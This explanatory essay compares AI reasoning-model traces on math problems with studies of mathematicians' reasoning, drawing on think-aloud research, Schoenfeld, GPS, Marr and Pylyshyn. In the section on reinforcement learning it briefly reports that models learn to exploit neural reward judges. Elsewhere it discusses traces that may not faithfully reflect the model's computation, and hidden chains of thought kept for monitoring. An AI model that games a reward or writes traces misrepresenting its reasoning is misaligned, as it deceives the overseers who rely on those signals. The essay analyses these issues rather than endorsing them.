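# AI chain-of-thought reasoning in mathematics compared with how mathematicians reason

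## What a reasoning trace is and what the comparison is about

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its final answer. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since 2024, AI companies have trained many of them further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought, and these are called reasoning models. A reasoning trace is the record of one chain of thought on one problem. On mathematical problems, traces often read like the notes of a person thinking aloud, but this resemblance does not by itself show that the model reasons as a mathematician does, or that it can handle everything that a mathematician who wrote such notes could.

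Take a problem in the style of a school competition: for how many positive integers *n* is *n*² + 45 a perfect square? A reasoning model might write something like this (the example is invented, and shorter than most real traces):

> We need n² + 45 to be a square. Let me try small values. n = 1 gives 46, no. n = 2 gives 49, yes. n = 3, 4, 5 give 54, 61, 70, no. n = 6 gives 81, yes. n = 7, 8, 9, 10 give 94, 109, 126, 145, no. So the answer looks like 2. Wait, I have no reason to stop at 10. Let me set it up differently. If n² + 45 = m², then (m − n)(m + n) = 45. The factor pairs are 1 × 45, 3 × 15 and 5 × 9, and they give n = 22, n = 6 and n = 2. Check the new one: 22² = 484, and 484 + 45 = 529 = 23². Good. The answer is 3.

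A teacher who found these lines in a pupil's exercise book would conclude that the pupil guessed from small cases, saw that the guess had no proof, knew how to factorise a difference of squares, and checked the surprising value. If a model wrote them, the text alone does not show how it reached the answer. The doubt about stopping at 10 may have led to the factorisation. The model may instead have met this problem during training, and would have answered 3 whatever it had written on the way. The "wait" could also be little more than a habit that training strengthened because correct answers tended to follow it.

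### How a model writes a trace, and learns to write longer ones

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. If *x* is the problem and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

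P(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) · p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

So each token the model writes becomes input to the next. In the example, the list of factor pairs is already written when the model computes "n = 22", and the model can use it much as a person uses a line of scratch work. Each extra token also brings another round of computation. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, gives this as the reason for the feature, because a model that answers in a single pass has to be right the first time and cannot check its work or change its approach. But the model does not necessarily use the factor pairs it has written. The calculation inside the model that produces the probabilities may use the written pairs, something memorized in training, or both.

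The trace and the answer are the same sort of text. *What is reasoning* (August 2026) explains that the model emits a special marker before its working and another before its answer, and that a parser separates the two.

Before reasoning models, people usually got a chain of thought by asking for one, with an instruction such as "think step by step". According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, training now explicitly teaches the model to write a chain of thought before answering, and in effect searches for the chains that most help the model reach a high-reward final answer.

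That search is reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed public account of one version. For each training question the model writes 16 responses. A simple program compares each final answer with the known correct one and gives a reward for a match. It gives a second reward, with the same weight, for putting the working between the right markers. Each response then receives a score relative to its group:

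*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and 4 have the right answer. The 4 correct ones score about +1.73 and the other 12 about −0.58. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the correct ones more likely and responses like the others less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model.

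The score applies to the whole response. The invented trace above would earn full credit despite its false start. So would a trace in which two errors cancelled out, or one whose reasoning was unrelated to the answer, as long as it ended in 3. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the reward depends only on the final answer and places no constraint on the reasoning. DeepSeek also chose not to have a neural network judge the steps, because it had found that models in large-scale training learn to exploit such judges.

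Proof problems complicate this a little because they have no short answer to compare. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, mention theorem-proving data in the reinforcement learning of a Google DeepMind model. When the reward depends on a correct proof, the steps of that proof affect the reward, but the working that came before it still need not.

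Models can develop long reasoning traces without being asked to. While DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, its average response grew steadily longer. Over the same training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. These parallel increases are only weak evidence that longer responses improved accuracy. Stronger evidence came at step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Length and accuracy both jumped, so the higher limit seems to have helped.

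Training can lengthen a trace without improving the reasoning, though. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to reward long responses directly, in which the responses grew longer but accuracy stayed roughly the same. The model was small and worked on images, so the result may not carry over to large models doing mathematics.

### Raw traces, summaries and finished proofs

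A raw trace is the text exactly as the model produced it. A summarised trace is a shortened or rewritten version, often written by a second model. A finished proof is an argument the model writes for a reader after solving the problem. In the example, a summary might read "I tested small values, then factored a difference of squares and found three solutions." The proof would begin at (*m* − *n*)(*m* + *n*) = 45 and take two lines. The summary keeps the change of method but omits the wrong answer, 2. The proof omits both. Mathematicians also publish finished proofs, so the fair comparison for a raw trace is a think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what a person says while solving a problem.

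Outsiders normally see summaries and proofs. This practice began with o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that the company would hide o1's raw chains of thought and show a summary written by a model. Its reasons included competitive advantage and the wish to monitor chains of thought that had not been trained to please users. According to its current documentation, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI still hides the raw text from developers but charges them for the reasoning tokens, which range from a few hundred to tens of thousands depending on the problem. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries that developers receive only if they request them. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, omits the summary by default on its recent models, and offers no setting that returns the raw text.

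According to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary.

The main exceptions are open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers how to handle raw traces, which the company's hosted models do not expose. People outside the companies who want to count the steps in raw traces have to work largely with open-weight models, but some of the most impressive mathematics has come from models whose raw traces no outsider has read. For example, when an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points in the plane, the company published *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution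 to the Unit Distance Problem*, which describes itself as a "rewritten summary". The original output stayed private, as Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* notes.

Some systems may have no single line of thought to publish. Luong and Lockhart explain that Gemini's Deep Think mode explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before it answers. Even an honest summary would be partly invented if it presented this process as a single line of thought.

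### Three kinds of resemblance, and capability

A reasoning trace can resemble human reasoning in its wording, its steps, or the computation that produces it, and evidence of one kind of resemblance is not necessarily evidence of another.

Surface resemblance is likeness in wording and tone, such as the use of "let me try", "wait" or "good". It is the easiest resemblance to notice but the least informative, because models learn from human writing and developers can train the tone directly. DeepSeek did so before the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1, using thousands of examples written in what the paper *DeepSeek-R1* calls a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process". OpenAI, by contrast, argued in 2024 that it could not train user preferences onto the chain of thought if it wanted to use the chain for monitoring. The same conversational tone can therefore have different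 origins in two models, and in a summarised trace it may come from the summariser.

Some of these words mark real changes of direction. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often appear where DeepSeek's models reconsider something they have already written. Reconsidering is one kind of step, and structural resemblance is similarity in which kinds of step occur, how often, and in what order. To study it, researchers divide a trace into episodes, which are stretches of work with one function, such as planning, exploring or verifying. The invented trace opens with exploration and a tentative conclusion. It continues with backtracking, which means abandoning one approach and returning to an earlier point, and then a new plan, some calculation and a check. Anthropic describes Claude's thinking in similar terms, saying that it restates the question,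 tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. Structural resemblance doesn't depend on sounding human, since a page of terse symbols could share this pattern with a human transcript and a page full of friendly hesitation might contain no checking at all.

Process resemblance is similarity in the computation that produces the answer. A person who has the pair 1 × 45 finds *n* by subtracting 1 from 45 and halving. The model may have reached 22 in a similar way, or it may have reached 22 by another route that didn't use the factor pairs it wrote down. Finding out which requires either experiments that alter the written steps or measurements inside the model, not just reading more traces.

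A related idea is faithfulness, the degree to which a trace accurately describes the computation that determined the answer. A trace can be faithful without resembling human reasoning, for example if it correctly records that the system tested every *n* up to ten thousand. If a trace is faithful and also has a human structure, there is a fair case that the system's process resembles a person's, at least at the level of detail of the written steps.

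Company descriptions tend not to distinguish between these kinds of similarity. OpenAI introduced o1's chain of thought by comparing it with a person who thinks for a long time before answering a hard question, then said that o1 learns to recognise and correct its mistakes. The second claim needs separate evidence because it describes an ability, while the comparison is only about time spent thinking.

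Capability means what a model can reliably do across a class of problems, including problems it hasn't been tested on. If the 45 in the example is changed to 46, no *n* works, because each factor pair, 1 × 46 and 2 × 23, has one odd and one even member, which makes *n* a fraction. A system that has learned the method answers 0. One that has learned only what such solutions look like might list two factor pairs and report two solutions, even if its trace for 45 was flawless. A pocket calculator, by contrast, multiplies reliably without resembling a pupil at all, so no kind of resemblance is necessary for capability. Whether any kind helps predict capability has to be tested.

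Public evidence of AI's mathematical ability consists mostly of answers and proofs, and it has changed very fast. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. That summer, Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students write proofs for six hard problems, but only after experts translated the problems into formal languages and the computers ran for two to three days. Luong and Lockhart report that a year later Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5 hours and scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score certified by the IMO's coordinators. OpenAI also scored 35, as graded by three former medallists. The organisers cautioned, in a report carried by Himalaya Times (2025), that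 they could not verify how much computing power the AI models had used or whether humans had been involved. A model by the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect score in July 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. AI also contributed to research mathematics that year. OpenAI (2026) announced the unit distance result in May. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model in a June test of previously unseen problems still solved only 6 out of 10, short of top mathematicians. But by late November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture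 about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

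## How mathematicians' reasoning has been studied

Finished proofs omit most of the working, so researchers who want to compare AI reasoning traces with human reasoning have had to collect records of the human reasoning in other ways. *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests an exhibit where visitors could watch mathematicians at work, as they can watch scientists preparing fossils at the Smithsonian, since it is hard to see how else anyone would learn what mathematicians do. Researchers have asked mathematicians to describe their own work, recorded people thinking aloud, filmed mathematicians at blackboards and scanned their brains, but each of these methods misses part of the work.

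### Mathematicians on their own work

In the best-known self-report, in *The Foundations of Science*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré describes struggling with a class of functions he called Fuchsian, then forgetting his mathematical work while travelling. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define these functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared him for the idea. He felt certain of it, went on with a conversation, and checked the result only when he got home.

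In *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, Hadamard (1945) discussed Poincaré's account and added his own. Once, when a noise woke him abruptly, he immediately saw a solution he had long searched for, in a direction quite different from those he had tried. According to Liljedahl, a researcher in mathematics education, Hadamard turned such experiences into a theory with four stages: initiation, incubation, illumination and verification. The mathematician first works on the problem deliberately, usually without success, and then puts it aside. Hadamard held that unconscious work continues during this incubation. Then the idea arrives, and the mathematician consciously checks it and writes it out. If the theory is right, even a complete transcript of Poincaré's conscious thoughts would omit the unconscious work that led to his discovery.

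Hadamard knew that introspection may disturb a person's thinking, because they have to think and observe their thinking at the same time, although he believed this mattered less for invention than for other mental activity. Observing from outside avoids this interference but gives only indirect information. It also requires comparing many cases, which are hard to find because discoveries are rare.

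One early questionnaire shows why it helps to ask more than a few famous people. The mathematician Maillet asked his colleagues about the common belief that solutions come to mathematicians in dreams. Most of the 69 who answered had never had such a dream, had dreamed nonsense, or could not say precisely what problem they had dreamed about. Hadamard concluded that mathematical dreams have no serious significance, and pointed out that people could easily mistake an experience like the one he had on waking for a dream.

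Stories of sudden insight have a similar problem, because people remember and retell the ideas that turned out to be right. Still, feeling certain of an idea does seem to be some evidence that it is correct. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*, a review of psychological research, reports that sudden solutions tend to be more accurate than those reached step by step, on tasks including anagrams, picture puzzles and working out magic tricks. But these puzzles are much smaller than a research problem, and a mathematician still has to verify the solution.

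George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) gives advice on solving problems, unlike Poincaré's memoir. According to ASCD's *How Did You Solve It?*, Pólya divided problem-solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out, and looking back at the answer and the process. He also described heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as examining special cases (for example, trying *n* = 1, 2 and 3 before looking for a general method) or setting a subgoal.

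Many mathematicians recognised their own habits in Pólya's book, but teachers had little success in getting students to use the heuristics. Schoenfeld (1992), in *Learning to Think Mathematically*, attributed this to the heuristics themselves, because each covers many narrower strategies. For a problem about whole numbers, a useful special case may be a small number, while for one about polynomials it may be a polynomial whose roots are easy to find. "Examine special cases" correctly describes both strategies but leaves out how the expert knew which cases to examine. Labels like this have the same limitation when applied to transcripts of a mathematician's or an AI's reasoning.

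William Thurston, a leading geometer of the late twentieth century, argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians' work is to find ways for people to understand mathematics. He thought people often misdescribe this aim by picturing mathematicians as starting from axioms and looking for a chain of deductions to a theorem. He points to the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with a massive computer calculation. In his view, mathematicians still wanted a proof that a person could understand, and the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

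Thurston describes language as only one part of mathematical thinking, which also uses vision, a sense of movement, logic, association, and a feel for processes that unfold in time. He found that words, logic and detailed pictures "rattling around" in his mind could get in the way of intuition. Written mathematics leaves out much of this. One specialist can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in minutes, using gestures, drawings and sound effects. The same proof takes an hour in a talk, and 15 or 20 pages in a paper that a specialist may need days to read.

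Thurston's essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote the essay without mentioning this. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn called it thoughtful but objected that it steered away from what they saw as the ultimate goal, proof in the written record. An expert can apply Jaffe and Quinn's standard to a text without knowing how its author thinks, whereas Thurston's standard concerns what happens in people's minds, where evidence is much harder to get.

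### The objection that people misreport their own thinking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and solutions. They cite Poincaré and Hadamard in support, and observe that creative people almost always describe themselves as bystanders who are merely the first to see the result of work hidden from them.

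Their best example for problem-solving is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. People found several solutions easily, and after each one Maier asked for another. A much harder solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

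Maier then asked the participants how the idea had come to them. They gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some participants had also seen a decoy hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had shown to be useless. All of these participants said the decoy had helped and denied that the real hint had played any part.

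Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own thinking are often making a plausible guess about its causes. The guess may be correct, but an outsider could have made it too. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a person's report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

They do accept that people know a lot about the contents of their minds, including what they are attending to and the intermediate results of their thinking. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. He probably had, but that does not show that the image produced the solution. Similarly, a mathematician who reports noticing a symmetry and then seeing a proof may have had both thoughts but be wrong about how they were connected.

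### When a spoken record is trustworthy

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell used spoken records to test computer models of human problem-solving. Later, in *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a theory of which verbal reports to trust, based on the limits of short-term memory. Short-term memory holds only a few items at a time, and people can report them while they are there. Some are lost moments later, and people who are asked about them then may guess.

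For a think-aloud protocol to be trustworthy, the person should talk while working, or at the latest immediately afterwards, and should say whatever is on their mind rather than select thoughts of one kind. Above all, they should not explain themselves, because explaining requires information they would not otherwise have attended to, and looking for it changes their thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1998) make the same distinction between thinking aloud and describing or explaining one's thoughts in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*. By this standard, a teacher who talks a class through a solution is not producing a think-aloud protocol, even if the words sound similar.

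The theory also predicts what people will leave out when they think aloud. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head may report 315, which is 7 × 45, then 45 and the total, 765. But a person who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 directly and has no steps to report. As people practise a process, they stop using short-term memory for its intermediate steps, so they can no longer report them. People also tend to fall silent when the work gets hard. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

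Experts' reasoning is particularly hard to study from what they say as they work, because more of their skill lies in recognition, which leaves little to report. Given *n*² + 45 = *m*², a student might talk through several attempts before finding the factorisation, while a mathematician may just say "difference of squares". Ericsson and Simon mention similar gaps in the reports of chess grandmasters.

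Ericsson and Simon reply that their own theory would predict bad reports under the conditions that produced most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. Experimenters had often asked their questions too late, or asked questions that people could answer without remembering anything. Some had asked participants why they behaved differently from people in another group, a comparison that had never been part of the participants' thinking. Ericsson and Simon add that, in Maier's cord experiment, the people who forgot the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint. Others tend to leave out this detail.

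Ericsson and Simon also have positive evidence. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people placed the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Durkin recorded people thinking aloud over block puzzles in the hope of catching sudden insights. Some of them did report a sudden idea, but the recordings always included the steps leading up to it. Ericsson and Simon therefore regard the evidence for unexplained insight as mainly anecdotal. Their case is good for puzzles that take one sitting, but weaker for Poincaré's insight at Coutances, because nobody recorded his thinking in the weeks before it and nobody can now reconstruct his preparation.

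Both sides accept that people can report what they are attending to and the intermediate results they reach. They disagree about whether people are aware of the processes that lead from one result to the next, and no one has settled this. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. Later experiments did not fully support Ericsson and Simon's claim that thinking aloud leaves thinking unchanged. Thinking aloud altered people's accuracy on two of four tasks, simple addition and a choice between gambles. Reports from memory were worse, with substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four tasks.

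A good think-aloud protocol is a fair record of what a person attended to and in what order. It is much weaker evidence of why one thought followed another. Researchers can therefore compare its steps with those in an AI reasoning trace with some confidence, but they cannot treat the protocol as a full account of how the person reasoned.

### Students, experts and episodes

Schoenfeld used recordings of this kind to study how people manage their time on an unfamiliar problem. He divided each attempt into episodes of six types: reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying. He then drew a timeline of each attempt, showing what the person was doing at each minute. Researchers have since applied his categories to the traces of reasoning models.

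Schoenfeld's slides, also titled *Learning to Think Mathematically*, describe two students who were asked which three points on a circle form the triangle with the largest area, and why. They correctly guessed that the triangle is equilateral and began to compute its area. After twenty minutes Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, and they could not say. It would not have helped much, because the area of one triangle does not show that all the others are smaller. A short argument can justify the guess instead. If two sides are unequal, sliding the corner between them along the circle until they are equal makes the triangle taller on the same base, so no triangle with unequal sides can be the largest.

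The students knew enough geometry to make this argument, but they failed because they never stopped to ask whether the calculation was worth doing. Schoenfeld had more than a hundred videotapes of high-school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whatever happened.

Schoenfeld describes a mathematician working on a difficult problem outside his usual field. The mathematician had fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students who tried the same problem, but he solved it and most of the students did not. He spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem, and he commented repeatedly on how the work was going. He had plenty of bad ideas, but he dropped them when they led nowhere. Schoenfeld concluded that monitoring one's own work, and changing course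 when necessary, is a large part of expertise.

Carlson and Bloom (2005), in *The cyclic nature of problem solving*, studied 12 mathematicians, each working on four mathematical tasks. The mathematicians oriented themselves, planned, executed and checked, and often went back to planning after a check. Planning included a smaller loop in which they imagined an approach, played it out in their minds, and judged whether it would work before committing to it. Carlson and Bloom thought the mathematicians made these decisions well because they could draw on a large store of well-connected knowledge and could manage their emotions when they were stuck.

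Counting steps can mislead, because a mathematician who rejects an approach after imagining it for a few seconds may say only "no, that won't work", or nothing. An AI's written trace with ten abandoned approaches might look far less disciplined than a human transcript with two, even if the mathematician considered just as many.

In all of these recordings, people also worked on problems that somebody else chose and that they could attempt in one sitting. Nobody has a think-aloud protocol of a mathematician spending two years on an open problem, with conversations, seminars, reading and long periods spent on other things. Evidence about research mathematics still comes mostly from the kind of recollection that Ericsson and Simon trusted least.

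### At the blackboard and in the scanner

Researchers can record mathematicians at work rather than rely entirely on what they say. Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, filmed mathematicians with PhDs working alone at blackboards in their own departments. The problems came from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates, which is so hard that the median score in most years is zero or one out of 120. The main analysis covers six mathematicians, who each tried to prove two conjectures, for a total of 12 sessions lasting about four hours altogether.

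One researcher, who did not know the hypothesis, marked each time a mathematician's attention moved to an equation, diagram or other item on the board. Another marked each time a mathematician voiced a sudden insight, for example by saying "aha" or "I see", and found 24 cases. The aim was to find out whether the movements of attention changed before these insights were voiced.

To find out, Tabatabaeian and colleagues measured how unpredictable each movement was. The measure, called surprisal, is

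*h* = −log₂ *P*(*E* | *C*)

where *E* is a shift of attention from one item to another and *C* is what the mathematician had done in the previous 60 seconds. A shift that was certain to happen has a surprisal of 0, one with a probability of a half scores 1, and one with a probability of an eighth scores 3. In one session, a mathematician usually looked from a line representing an interval to a nearby list of numbers, a shift that scored about 1.2 on average. Then, about thirty seconds before an insight, she looked from the line to a triangle on the far side of the board. That shift had a probability of only 0.11 and scored 3.16.

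The same thing happened on average across the sessions. Surprisal began to rise more than two minutes before an insight and fell sharply after it. The mean was 1.23 just before an insight and 1.25 just after, compared with 1.07 at other times. This was a small change, since a typical shift had a probability of about 43% just before an insight and about 48% at other times. When the researchers randomly reordered the movements within each session 500 times, they rarely got a rise this large before the insights (*P* = 0.03). They averaged around insights whose timing they already knew, and predicting a single insight in advance would be much harder.

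The result supports Durkin's view that gradual changes precede a sudden idea, without relying on the mathematicians' memories. Poincaré may have accurately described how it felt for an idea to come from nowhere, even if something was changing beforehand. But the videos do not show what was changing before the mathematicians' insights. Tabatabaeian and colleagues suggest that frustration may make a mathematician less attached to an old idea, or that the mathematician may deliberately start looking for new connections. They also suggest that the board may help, since a mathematician can see together two things that would be hard to hold in mind at once. Scientific American quotes Cristopher Moore, a physicist and mathematician who was not involved, as wishing for deep interviews to complement the statistics.

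Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene, in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (2016), scanned the brains of professional mathematicians and equally qualified academics from other fields while they judged whether spoken statements about advanced mathematics or general knowledge were true. In the mathematicians, the mathematical statements activated a network of frontal, parietal and temporal regions, whether the topic was algebra, analysis, topology or geometry. This network had little overlap with the areas that handle language and general knowledge, but it overlapped with regions that respond to numbers in mathematicians and non-mathematicians alike.

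*Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* reports a similar result for a much simpler task. When people listened to sequences of two sounds, the complexity of the sequence affected activity in brain regions involved in calculation. The researchers took this as a sign that the brain has several internal "languages" for different kinds of structure.

These findings fit with what some mathematicians say about themselves. Hadamard insisted that words were absent from his mind when he was really thinking, and he printed a letter in which Albert Einstein said much the same. But Amalric and Dehaene's participants judged short statements rather than inventing proofs, and a scanner can show where brain activity changes but not what argument someone is following. Their result doesn't show that mathematicians can do without language, though it suggests that a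 spoken protocol is partly a translation of thinking that took place in another form.

### More than one human way of working

Mathematicians also differ from one another. Hadamard doubted that there was a single mathematical aptitude and thought there were several kinds of mathematical mind. Tabatabaeian and colleagues found that the mathematicians they studied varied considerably in how many items they put on the board and how they moved between them. One mathematician used the board quite differently for two proofs.

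One person can think about a single concept in several ways. Thurston lists seven ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed, a set of rules for manipulating symbols, and what one sees when looking at a curve under an increasingly powerful microscope. He remembered learning each of these as something new and then working to reconcile it with the others. He then skips to number 37 on the list, a definition in terms of Lagrangian sections and cotangent bundles, to illustrate that a mental image that is clear to one person can intimidate another.

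Anyone who claims that a model reasons "like a human" therefore has to specify which human, and on what task. A trace in which the model picks an approach in the first few lines and then calculates for forty pages closely resembles the work of Schoenfeld's students, while one in which the model repeatedly checks whether its approach is working is more like the work of his mathematician.

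## What a match between a human record and a machine record can establish

More than sixty years before reasoning models existed, Newell and Simon (1961) presented the General Problem Solver in *GPS*. They meant the program as a theory of human thinking, and they tested it by comparing the steps it printed with a student's think-aloud protocol on problems of the same kind. Researchers now make similar comparisons with reasoning traces, but a match was better evidence of a shared process in 1961 than it is for a language model.

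### Why the match counted for the General Problem Solver

The problems were exercises in symbolic logic. The solver received a starting expression, a target and a list of permitted rules, and had to use the rules to turn the starting expression into the target. The program, GPS, used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared the current expression with the target, picked out a difference, and looked up a rule that reduces differences of that kind. If the rule did not fit the expression, GPS set a subgoal of changing the expression until the rule fit. For example, the start might be "R, and if not P then Q" and the target "Q or P, and R". R is at the wrong end, so one rule swaps the two halves. Another rule replaces "if not P then Q" with "P or Q", and a last swap gives "Q or P".

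GPS printed its goals as it worked. A student who says "I have to get the R over to the other side" is stating the same sort of goal, so a researcher can go through the two records together and mark where they agree. It is difficult to decide what to count as one step. The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn discusses how Newell and Simon handled this in later work in "Constraining Functional Architecture", a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984). They drew each protocol as a graph of what the person knew at each point, then looked for the smallest set of operations that would explain the most moves. If the operations are too large, the problem-solving happens inside them and the graph doesn't show it. If they are too small, the person's choices look arbitrary, because the plan that determines them was made much earlier.

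A match between GPS and the student was informative for two reasons. First, the printed steps were the program's computation, or at least a direct report of it. GPS printed a goal because it was working on that goal, and anyone could check this by reading the code. Second, nobody had trained GPS on protocols, so it had no student talk to imitate. If its goals came in the same order as a student's, a good explanation was that the student was doing something like means-ends analysis.

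The second reason needs qualifying, because Newell and Simon had studied protocols before they wrote the program. Pylyshyn warns that people who design machines to do intelligent things smuggle in human knowledge of the task, and that a theory explains nothing if it has as many adjustable parts as there are observations. GPS passes this second test to the extent that a few general mechanisms reproduced many of the student's steps. A program patched after every new transcript would have matched the steps just as well but explained much less.

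Unlike GPS, a language model writes traces that do not directly record its calculations, and it is trained on human writing that includes worked solutions and discussions of how people got stuck.

### The same answer and the same procedure

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to understand any device that processes information, and these levels help specify what two systems might share. His example was a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition is the operation that fits our ideas about a fair bill (for instance, the order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the total). The middle level is how the register represents the numbers and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses to combine them. The bottom level is the physical machinery.

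A child who adds from right to left and carries digits may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, although one has a brain and the other has transistors. Two devices can also perform the same task with different algorithms, since there are usually several that work. A model's reasoning process would resemble a mathematician's if the two used similar algorithms. This is possible despite their different hardware, but matching answers are not enough to establish it.

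Pylyshyn distinguishes weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure to produce it. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, treats Pylyshyn's scheme as a parallel to Marr's.

The earlier competition problem can be generalized to counting the positive integers *n* for which *n*² + *k* is a perfect square. One program tries every *n* up to (*k* − 1)/2, above which no solution exists. Another finds the factor pairs of *k* by testing every whole number up to the square root of *k* as a divisor, and keeps the pairs that give a positive whole number for *n*. The two programs always give the same count, so they are weakly equivalent. When *k* is 45, the first program needs 22 tests and the second needs 6. When *k* is 4,501, the first needs 2,250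 and the second needs 67. So when *k* grows about a hundredfold, the first program's work grows by about the same factor, while the second's grows only about elevenfold.

Pylyshyn proposes this kind of comparison as a practical test. Total time means little because it depends on the machine, but as the input changes, two systems that follow the same procedure should slow down in the same pattern. He regards this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. Marr suggests comparing errors as well, since different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at their limits. Someone who tests values of *n* one at a time is likely to miss large solutions such as 22, while someone who lists factor pairs is more likely to forget that *n* must be a whole number. Such evidence led Marr to give up his first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, because it did not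 fit experiments on human perception.

Some psychologists thought that strong equivalence could not be established, because psychology has only behaviour to go on and two models can produce the same behaviour. Pylyshyn replied that every science has only observations to go on, and nobody concludes from this that the shape of the Earth is unknowable. He added that observations play different parts in a theory. The theory has to produce the solver's answers, and reaction times and think-aloud protocols are evidence about how the solver reached them.

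Pylyshyn's example of how this can go wrong applies to language models. In it, a program prints an answer to each problem together with the number of seconds a person would take. Even if every prediction were accurate, Pylyshyn would not accept the program as a model of the person's thinking, because it calculates the time as one more output instead of taking longer on the problems that need more work. Similarly, a language model that writes "wait, let me check that" could be producing words that are normally evidence of checking without doing any checking.

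The comparison is inexact because the tokens of a trace feed back into the model, while the imaginary program never reuses the time it prints. A trace therefore falls somewhere between GPS's printed goals and the fake reaction time, but nobody can tell where by reading it.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an extreme case of the same behaviour coming from a different process. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could hold a sensible conversation on anything, yet Block says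 it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the list did all the thinking.

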